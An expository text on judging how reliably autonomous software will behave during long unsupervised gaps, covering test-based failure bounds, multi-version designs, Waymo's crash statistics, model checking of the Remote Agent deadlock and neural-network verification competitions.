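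Progress slows because testing finds the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system that needed 12 times as much total testing to raise its average time between failures 3.6-fold. They also cite Adams's study of large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a bad measure of reliability. Fixes can also introduce new faults that make the system worse by any amount, and the old version's hours without failure don't rule that out.

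### Why several versions don't solve the problem

Engineers make hardware more reliable by duplicating it, so they might have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, at least two fail together about 3 × (10^-6)^2 of the time, or three times in 10^12 executions. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in 10^8 hours. Testers could apparently demonstrate this reliability by showing only that each version fails no more than once in a million executions.

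The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Independence is doubtful because separate teams tend to struggle with the same inputs. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest, then each version fails on one input in 1,000. Independence would imply that a given pair fails together on one input in a million. But even if the two versions fail independently among the hard inputs, they fail together on a hundredth of them, or one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

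Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Such experiments can expose dependence in fairly unreliable software, but very reliable software fails too rarely for them to establish independence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10^5 hours and joint failures occur once in 10^7 hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if the versions failed independently. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure.

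Several versions can still be better than one. Littlewood and Strigini report that diversity improved reliability in experiments, though by much less than it would if the versions failed independently. The builder of a probe may reasonably include a second version, but cannot estimate how safe the pair is by multiplying the two failure rates.

### How long a clean record is likely to continue

The 3/*n* bound gives a limit on the failure rate, but an operator about to lose contact wants the chance that the system will last until contact returns. Littlewood and Strigini calculated it for a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. They assumed that the failure rate λ is constant, that test conditions match those of use, and that the observer initially treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After the clean run, the probability density of λ is *t*₀ × e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates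 have become unlikely. Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, e^(−λ*t*), over that distribution gives:

chance of surviving *t* more hours = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 100 hours is 91%, and its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 9%. For a 99% chance of surviving a communication gap, the failure-free run must be 99 times as long as the gap. A month-long gap would require more than eight years of testing on one machine.

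Littlewood and Strigini concede that treating every failure rate as equally plausible is "rather unrealistic", since engineers usually know something about what they have built. They therefore asked what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the observer had to start with a 46% belief that it would last that long, so the tests raised that belief by only four percentage points.

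In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers found their basic message still valid but thought the main source of doubt had shifted. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the trustworthiness of the test harness and the oracle now mattered more than the number of tests. They also objected when readers credited them with a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The level of reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, and a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are very different from an air traffic control network.

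### From one decision to a whole gap

Developers often report success rates per decision, which can make a system look much more dependable than it would be over a long period without supervision. If each decision has a 99.9% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of 1,000 correct decisions in a row is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

For a 99% chance of getting through *N* decisions without an error, each decision can fail with a probability of only about 0.01/*N*. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, make the same calculation for safety systems. The 3/*n* bound then gives the number of clean tests needed to support the claim with 95% confidence:

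| Decisions during the gap | Permitted failure rate per decision | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The tests must cover 300 times as many decisions as the gap, while Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires 99 times as many hours. The figures differ because their formula averages over all possible failure rates, whereas the table requires 95% confidence that the true rate is low enough. A simulator running 1,000 decisions a second could finish 300,000 in five minutes, but a vehicle making one decision a minute in the field would need 208 days.

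The 37% figure is based on the assumptions that errors occur at random and that any error ruins the mission. In practice, many errors are recoverable, and errors often cluster. If 1% of missions meet conditions in which the system gets a tenth of its decisions wrong, and it makes no mistakes in the other missions, 99.9% of its decisions are correct, but 99% of missions are flawless. Testers can't distinguish these situations using only the success rate per decision.

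Testers can avoid the problem by treating the whole gap in supervision as one test. They run the system 300 independent times in representative conditions, each time for as long as the gap. If no run ends in serious failure, the chance of failure in the next gap is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This requires the same 300,000 decisions, but it allows for recoverable errors and makes no assumption about how errors cluster within a run. Evaluators of AI agents use repeated complete runs for similar reasons.

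### The premises behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, that they follow the operational profile, that the system hasn't changed and that the oracle catches every failure. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true failure rate can be far above the calculated bound.

Tests provide less evidence when their outcomes depend on each other. If conditions within each of 300 runs are so similar that the outcome of the first decision predicts the other 999, the 300,000 decisions count as only 300 independent tests. The upper bound on failures per decision then rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for driverless cars, whose successive miles may not count as separate tests.

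A small mismatch in the operational profile can also invalidate a long failure-free record. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode in which it doesn't perform its critical function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurs in the recorded history but occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

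A system's state can change as it runs, even without an update. The calculations for hours of operation assume that the chance of failure in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the system has been running. A slow memory leak violates this assumption. If the leak crashes the system after 30 days, the system would still pass any number of one-day tests, provided that testers restarted it before each one. If a system will go unsupervised for a month, testers therefore need at least some month-long runs, or another way to reproduce the state that the system will have reached by then.

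An oracle that overlooks half of all failures at random doubles the bound, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If the oracle always overlooks one kind of failure, the tests provide no bound on that kind. Records may also lack necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an on-board monitor that can fail either by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. It found that logs recording failures without their type could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tried to interpret them cautiously.

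Three common changes affect these premises differently:

| Premise | Software update | New region | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Usually unaffected | Usually unaffected | Broken if the adversary repeats a successful attack |
| Known operational profile | May shift, as new choices lead to new situations | Broken | Broken |
| Unchanged system | Broken | Usually unaffected | Broken if the adversary alters the software or its memory |
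| Reliable oracle | Doubtful if the intended behaviour changed | Doubtful where local rules differ | Doubtful if false data hide failures |

A new region requires a new operational profile, and an update requires fresh tests or an argument for why the old ones still apply. An adversary weakens the statistical argument more than either change does, because a failure that occurs once in a million random cases can occur every time if someone finds its trigger and reproduces it. Rarity then offers little protection, and the builder needs to show something closer to the system never failing.

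### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have reviewed its code, proved some of its properties or built similar systems that worked. Zhao and colleagues argue that such work better supports the claim that software has no faults than the claim that it fails at some particular tiny rate. They therefore estimate the software's "probability of perfection", the chance that it will never fail in a specified operating environment.

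This probability doesn't fall as the gap gets longer. Someone who is 99% sure that a program is perfect can be at least 99% sure that it will survive any number of demands. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine such a belief with a clean record. Let *P* be the initial probability that the software has no faults, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty version would have survived the test period. After a clean test, the chance of surviving another period of the same length is:

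(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*²) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*)

*x* is unknown, so a cautious assessor can use the value that gives the lowest chance of survival. If *P* is 50%, the worst case is *x* = 0.41, which gives an 83% chance. If *P* is 90%, the worst case gives 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who began with no such belief, could expect only a 50% chance. For much longer periods, the guaranteed chance falls towards *P*.

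Strigini and Povyakalo point out that an assumption that looks pessimistic before the tests can produce an optimistic conclusion afterwards. Suppose an assessor assumes that the software, if faulty, would fail almost every time. A run of tests without failure would then nearly rule out a fault, and the assessor would be confident that the software is perfect. The worst case is therefore a faulty version that fails less often.

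*P* is hard to justify. A company might cite earlier products built by the same method. But if it starts with no opinion about the method and all ten of those products succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *n* successes, gives the next one only a 92% chance of succeeding. The company also can't be certain that the earlier products were free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rejects perfection as unrealistic for driving software that relies on machine learning.

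Perfection is more plausible for a small backup. Suppose a complex controller fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its simple backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the chance of both failing on a random demand is then at most the product, one in a million. Zhao and colleagues explain that multiplying is safer here than with software versions that vote, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the controller does. The two systems' failures on individual demands therefore don't have to be independent, but the backup's imperfection must be independent of whether the controller fails on a given demand, once the two probabilities are known.

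Conservative Bayesian inference can also be used for systems that nobody expects to be perfect. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, and calculates with the least favourable probabilities consistent with it. For the 1,000-decision gap, the failure rate must be below 1 in 100,000. An assessor who starts with that 90% belief needs about 83,000 tests without failure to reach 95% confidence that the system meets this requirement, compared with 300,000 under the 3/*n* bound. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the number is 327,000, and at 10% it is 571,000.

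*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this method could make the testing of driverless cars feasible if confidence in them is already relatively high. That condition matters because much of the final confidence was there before testing began. The method is valuable when the initial belief comes from solid evidence, such as an earlier version's record and a convincing argument that the new version is no worse. If the belief is just a developer's optimism, the method leaves fewer tests that could correct it. Bishop and colleagues, whose work Salako and Muhammad summarise, avoid requiring all the confidence at the outset by predicting only a limited period ahead and expanding use as safe operation accumulates.

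### What 271 million driverless miles show

A large fleet gathers experience faster than any test programme. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers on similar streets in the same places. The counts below follow from its published differences, and the 95% intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes alone:

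| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The evidence on common injuries is strong and includes analysis from outside Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The second figure is based on 64 crashes and has an interval of roughly 59–75%. The reduction also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while the small sample from Austin showed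 a 4% increase. It is therefore risky to predict performance in a new city from an average over several others.

Small samples are even less informative about serious harm. In 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta. Drivers with the typical human crash rate would average about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance, but they would have none about 30% of the time.

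Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses one failure in 100 million miles as the standard of an average human driver, roughly the US rate of fatal crashes. By the 3/*n* bound, a fleet needs 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it meets this standard. Showing that it is ten times better would take 3 billion miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, the remaining miles would take about 13 years, and the software would change many times during that period.

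Waymo's figures combine many software releases. The company argues that separating them by release would leave too few miles for useful comparisons, and it assesses each new release separately before using it. The pooled record is good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about the latest version. It also excludes freeways and comes from cities with little or no snow. Other companies publish little or no mileage, according to IIHS, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for their cars.

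The record is also limited as evidence about communication gaps, because Waymo's cars could ask remote staff for help during these miles. We would need the crash rate while that help was unavailable. If the cars had been out of contact for 1% of the distance, or 2.7 million miles, and had no serious crash in that time, the 95% bound would still be 1.1 per million miles, about five times the human rate of 0.21. The miles would also be far from independent if many of them came from a single network failure like the one in San Francisco.

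## Proving that a property holds for every input

Formal verification tries to rule out the faults that tests can miss, using a mathematical proof that a model of the system has a stated property in every case the model allows. The claim has the form:

for every input *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in *Y*

Here *X* is the set of inputs that the proof covers, *Y* is the set of acceptable outputs, and *f* is the model, a mathematical description of what the system does. For a survey drone, *X* might contain every combination of battery level and distance from base up to 10 km, and *Y* every decision that brings the drone down safely with at least 5% of its charge left. The proof covers all these inputs without anyone trying them one by one, just as we can prove that a square is never negative without checking every number. If the system has state, each input in *X* is a starting state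 together with all the inputs the system receives afterwards.

Proving a property requires a model, a statement of the property in mathematical terms, and enough computing power to complete the proof. It does not require an operational profile, because a property that holds for every input in *X* holds however often each input occurs.

### Searching states instead of histories

Model checking automates such proofs for systems that move step by step between a finite number of states. An engineer supplies the start states, the transitions (which states can follow which) and the property. A program called a model checker begins at the start states, follows every transition, and records each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. If no reachable state violates the property, the property holds for the model. If one does, the program returns a trace, the sequence of steps from a start state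 to the violation, which engineers can replay to see what went wrong.

The search is feasible because two histories that lead to the same state have the same possible futures, so the model checker has to continue from that state only once. For example, a covering array would almost certainly miss a fault that appears after 20 silent steps in a row, given the 1.07 billion patterns of contact. If the system carries over only the number of steps since its last contact, the model needs 21 states, 0 to 20. Contact resets the state to 0, and each silent step raises it by one. The model checker reaches state 20 after checking at most 40 transitions and returns the trace of 20 silent steps.

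If the designers make the vehicle surface after 15 silent steps, and surfacing always restores contact, the search finds states 0 to 15 and then nothing new. This proves that the fault cannot occur in the model however long the mission lasts, which no number of test runs could prove.

Checking states instead of every order of steps similarly reduces the work for concurrent programs. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, but each process can be at only 11 points in its own sequence, so together they have 121 combinations of positions. Shared data adds more states, though usually far fewer than there are orders.

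But the number of possible states also grows quickly as components are added. Ten components with ten states each have 10 billion combinations, and each further component of this kind multiplies that by ten. A single counter with no upper limit makes the number infinite. Engineers therefore have to simplify the model until the search can finish, and that simplification accounts for much of the work and much of the risk.

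Some properties require something to happen eventually, such as "every request for help gets an answer". No single state can violate such a property, so the model checker searches for a loop that the system could repeat forever without the required event happening.

### The fault that stopped Remote Agent

In 1999, the Remote Agent software locked up while it was controlling Deep Space One. Researchers had found the same kind of fault in it two years earlier. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both episodes.

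In April and May 1997, while the software was still in development, the researchers used the SPIN model checker on part of its Executive, the component that carries out plans by running several tasks at once. One task may need a camera to stay on while another needs it off, so each task locks the conditions it needs in a shared table. A background process called the daemon compares this table with a database of the spacecraft's actual state. If a locked condition no longer holds, the tasks that rely on it must stop.

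The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model that kept little besides the operations on the lock table. This took about 12 person-weeks, and checking the model took about one more. Very little of that time was computation, since each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds.

The researchers used SPIN to check whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked condition eventually stops if that condition fails. SPIN exposed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one only made some code run twice. The programmers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

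One of the errors was a race, a fault that depends on which of two processes acts first. It unfolds like this:

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds everything consistent.
2. It compares the number of events so far with the number at its last check. The numbers match, so its next instruction is to sleep, which means to stop running until a signal arrives.
3. Before the daemon carries out that instruction, another process gets its turn on the processor. A locked condition fails, the event count rises, and a signal goes out.
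4. The daemon is not asleep yet, so the signal has nothing to wake and is lost.
5. The daemon gets its turn again and goes to sleep, because it has already made its comparison. The failed condition goes unnoticed.

The researchers suggested putting the comparison and the instruction to sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt.

Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, people on the ground noticed that it had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. Another part of the Executive contained the same error pattern. One process had missed a signal and gone to sleep, and the process that would have sent the next signal was waiting for the first. Neither could continue, a condition known as deadlock. The programmers had written this code after the 1997 check ended, so the check did not cover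 it.

More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed did not produce the deadlock. Nicola Muscettola, who worked on Remote Agent, told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing it. By the 3/*n* bound, 3,000 clean runs would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 per run, yet the fault appeared on the first run in space. The ground runs were probably a poor sample of what would happen in flight, though the team may just have had very bad luck. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which processes take turns is highly sensitive to the operating environment. A model checker avoids this sampling problem by trying every order, however unlikely.

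A group at NASA's Ames Research Center then tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled them. Their tool found the deadlock within a weekend. But the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is good evidence that model checking can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that it would have found the fault in the whole program unaided.

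Testing Remote Agent was still useful. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues' *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* reports that tests on the team's simplest simulators found more than 800 bugs in six months. Remote Agent was an experiment, and NASA did not hold it to the testing standards for flight software. More rigorous testing might have found the fault, although longer testing under the same ground conditions might well have missed it again.

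The outcome depended heavily on people. The spacecraft and most of the software looked healthy, and the ground team noticed the fault only because an expected command was missing. If the deadlock had occurred at the start of a long communication gap, the engine might have kept thrusting for the whole gap. The designers had also made it possible to disable Remote Agent completely with a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection.

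The team found the cause within a day and wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. They thought the patch had been tested too little and the fault was very unlikely to recur in the six hours the experiment still needed. Remote Agent flew again with a known fault and a contingency procedure, and it met its remaining objectives. That was a reasonable choice for six hours with engineers on watch. Choosing between a known fault and a little-tested repair would have been harder before a month without contact. Model checking could have shown whether the patch removed the race from the model, but it couldn't have ruled out side effects in code that the model omitted.

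### Splitting a neural network into cases

A neural network takes continuous numbers as inputs, so a program cannot list its possible inputs the way it lists the states of the Executive. Proofs about networks use ranges of numbers instead. Many networks consist largely of units that add up weighted inputs and then apply a function called a ReLU, max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

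Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and the output

max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each part separately. Both *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* lie between −1 and 1, so each max lies between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The sum could reach 2 only if both terms equaled 1 at once, which is impossible because *a* cannot be both larger and smaller than *b*.

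The requirement can be proved by splitting the inputs into two cases. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If *b* is larger, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases. Since the cases cover every input, two short calculations prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. A million random tests would produce outputs close to 1 and none above it, but they could not rule out a higher output for an input that was not tested.

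Each split fixes whether a unit passes its number on or outputs zero. Ten undecided units can give up to 2^10 (1,024) cases, and 300 can give up to 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90). Verification programs limit the number of cases by computing bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. Many units behave the same way across a small range of inputs and need no split. Most leading programs also use bounds that reflect how quantities vary together, which are tighter than plain intervals.

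These measures often work, but no known method is fast for every network. Researchers can turn a logic puzzle with hundreds of conditions into a ReLU network, so that deciding whether the network can produce a certain output amounts to solving the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing its outputs, as a technique called ReluSplitter does.

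### From ACAS Xu to today's networks

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks used to advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that combined case splitting with methods for solving linear equations and inequalities, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. A property might require, for example, that a network never indicate a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of these checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

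Verification has since become far faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each of which pairs one network with one property, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The programs proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that violates it, in the other 47.

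The main track of the competition contained 3,373 problems in 24 groups, up from 16 groups in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. Some of the winner's results were:

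| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
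| Small pictures, short time limit | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. The winner solved all but one of the problems with networks of up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, but left unsolved a fifth of those with far smaller networks and 3,072 inputs. The share of problems solved also depends on which problems the contributors chose. For the pictures in 100 classes, they removed the problems that a basic method could already prove. Another group contained 60 problems picked to include many hard ones, and the winner left 22 of the 60 unsolved. The 94% is therefore a good measure of progress on this collection, but not the chance that a company could verify its own network.

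Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. Those 60 problems came from six image classifiers trained to be provably stable. One classifier labelled 84% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and a verifier proved for 66% of all the pictures that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Another classifier, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, labelled 57% correctly and had proofs for 35%.

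The networks inside today's AI agents are far beyond this range. They are transformers, a more complicated design. One group of problems in the competition concerns transformers that classify pictures, but its contributors kept these networks small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Two other groups include larger networks with transformer parts, but those take only four or five inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters and produce long sequences of outputs, each depending on the last. No result in the competition comes close to proving that an agent built on such a model will act properly on every instruction.

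### Proofs that cover a gap of any length

For some controllers, proving the right property of a single decision can cover a month of decisions. Suppose *S* is a set of safe states, and a verifier proves that from every state in *S*, the next state is also in *S*. A system that starts in *S* then stays there forever, and *S* is called an invariant set. Test runs as long as the gap in supervision could only give an upper bound on the chance of failure.

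In one group of problems in the 2026 competition, the verifier has to establish whether a safe set is invariant across the whole range of states. Each network combines a controller with a model of the system it controls. The winner settled all 12 problems, half of them by finding a counterexample. Only two to six numbers describe each system's state, so the results do not extend to a car in traffic. But some of the functions that matter most during a gap in supervision, such as keeping a craft's temperature or charge within limits, may be small enough for such a proof.

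### When the verifier is wrong

Verification programs have bugs like any other software. In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for the winner and 94 for the program in fourth place. The last-place program, which was unfinished, had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples.

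Anyone can catch a false counterexample by running the network on the input, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another program finds a genuine counterexample. Some of the competition's problems therefore have known answers or contain hidden counterexamples that their authors planted. In the longer term, the organisers want programs to output proofs that separate software can check.

Such checks matter more now that AI can write verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its creators built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. A team that previously lacked the resources to develop a verifier may now be able to build one, but still needs a reason to trust it.

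### From the model to the machine

Even a flawless proof applies only to a model of the machine. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain that the real machine also has the proven property if certain assumptions linking the model to the machine and its surroundings hold. If an assumption fails, the machine may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it.

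Remote Agent shows how a model can differ from the program it represents. The researchers chose most of their simplifications by judgement and did not prove that an error in the program would also appear in the model. In the weekend model, for instance, the event counter went 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, so three new events looked the same as none. Every error they found in the 1997 model was also in the program, but the program may have contained others that the model left out.

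A safer kind of simplification produces a model that includes every behaviour of the program and possibly others. If no behaviour in the model violates the property, none in the program does either. The model can produce false alarms, because a violation may come from a behaviour that the program doesn't have. The Ames group built a tool that made such simplifications automatically by replacing the unbounded counters with yes-or-no facts, such as whether two counts were equal.

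Physical systems are harder to model because forces such as wind have no source code to analyze. One set of competition problems concerns the stability of a small drone, but represents the drone with a neural network trained to approximate its motion. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on capturing space debris that combined proofs, simulation and a physical testbed. Tests on the hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

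A network's arithmetic can differ from the arithmetic assumed in a proof. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and two computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change whether the property holds when an output is very close to the limit.

### Inputs that the proof never covered

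The set *X* can also be much smaller than "every input" suggests. Most proofs about image classifiers cover small changes to particular photographs. A proof for 10,000 photographs covers an enormous number of altered versions, but a rover's next picture will almost certainly not be among them. The ranges can also be very narrow. In one set of competition problems about indoor robots, the verifier has to show that a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof can reveal whether a classifier is fragile, but it provides little assurance about how the classifier will behave as a robot crosses the room.

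Language adds another difficulty. The competition includes small networks that classify sentences, such as one that detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. The contributors took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and defined a box containing the resulting lists. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies every point in that box correctly. But the proof doesn't cover the large model, which may turn a new wording of the sentence into numbers outside the box.

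Many guarantees also hold only from certain starting states. Li and colleagues found that published claims of safety and robustness often depend on such restrictions. This matters once a communication gap begins, because the machine may have drifted, lost a sensor or used more power than planned. If its state is then outside *X*, the proof does not apply, even if it covered the machine when it left port.

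### What counts as a pedestrian?

Some requirements have no mathematical form. Leahy and colleagues give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". It involves perceiving the pedestrian, deciding to stop and stopping, and engineers describe each step in different terms. Proving a property of any one step may be feasible, but connecting the steps is much harder.

Engineers often divide such a requirement into assumptions and guarantees, so that each part of the system has to work only if the other parts meet their guarantees. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. With a safety margin of about 3 metres, it needs 18 metres. An engineer can therefore prove that the car stops in time if its perception software reports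 every stationary pedestrian while they are still at least 18 metres away. If a wet road halves the braking force, the required distance rises to 28 metres.

The proof now depends on the assumption about perception, which nobody can state precisely because no formula picks out all the patterns of pixels that show a pedestrian, including a child behind a pram and a person in a costume. "Sensible plan" is even harder to define, because people often disagree about whether a plan is sensible even when they can see all of it.

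Researchers sometimes replace the undefined set with one that a computer can generate. In one example from the competition, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. The contributors connected it to a second network that generates the pictures from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check every picture generated from a given range of those numbers, which is an advance over checking small changes to a few photographs. But the proof covers a wet taxiway at dusk only if the generator can produce a faithful picture of one, and people have to judge that by looking at pictures.

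### How often researchers state their assumptions

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024 on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and labelled each assumption by subject. About 54% of the labels concerned modelling, such as how a model simplified the system. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, even though many of the guarantees depended on accurate measurements. Papers seldom stated assumptions specific to neural networks, and usually treated the networks like any other mathematical function. Of the guarantees, 27% concerned safety and only 4% recovery from faults.

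These figures count only the assumptions that researchers wrote down. According to the survey, researchers may have left some out because of page limits, and the broad modelling category may include some that belonged under sensing. The sample also favoured work on verification over reports from deployed systems. The figures are still a good reason for a buyer to ask what a proof assumes about the sensors.

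Some papers state such assumptions precisely. In one example from the survey, a controller is safe as long as no more than *k* of any *m* successive measurements are missing. An operator can check this condition against the sensor's record, and software on the machine can count missing measurements as they occur, but neither check is possible if the assumption is only that "the sensors work properly".

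Assumptions also limit how much confidence a proof can add. If a proof depends on ten assumptions and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold may be as low as 90%. Some of this doubt, such as whether the model matches the code, does not grow with time. But the longer the machine runs unsupervised, the more chances there are for a sensor to fail or for the weather to leave its assumed range, so a builder can't treat a proof as a guarantee that lasts indefinitely.

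### Why a narrow property may be enough

Despite these limits, proofs can be useful even when they cover only properties that are easy to formalise, because a system can fail from a narrow fault. Remote Agent stopped while its plan was going well because two processes were each waiting for the other. The rule that this must never happen can be stated without defining a good plan. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a vehicle always keeps enough charge to return without proving that it chooses the best places to survey. Designers can make such proofs easier by having a small component enforce the property and letting it override the rest of the system.

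Engineers still have to choose the right property to prove. A car that never moves satisfies "never hit anything", so they need to pair a rule about avoiding harm with one about making progress. Mars Global Surveyor needed a rule such as "point the main antenna at Earth at least once a day". A proof that the spacecraft obeyed this rule could have been valid for a model that assumed its memory was intact, but the real spacecraft had corrupted settings, turned away from Earth and lost contact.

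The most useful properties to prove before a long gap in supervision are those whose violation could cause irreversible harm before anyone could correct it. The proof's assumptions should include the likely faults. A failed proof attempt can also help if it produces a counterexample, because engineers can try it on the real system. A proof depends on all its assumptions, but if the real system fails on the counterexample, engineers have found a fault even if the model is inaccurate in other respects.

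## Searching for failures in simulation

When a system is too large or complicated for a proof, testers can still search for a counterexample, an input that makes the system break a stated requirement. This search is called falsification. Random tests mostly produce ordinary situations, so a falsification program uses the results of earlier runs to choose harder ones. It usually works in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and a computer can run thousands of tests.

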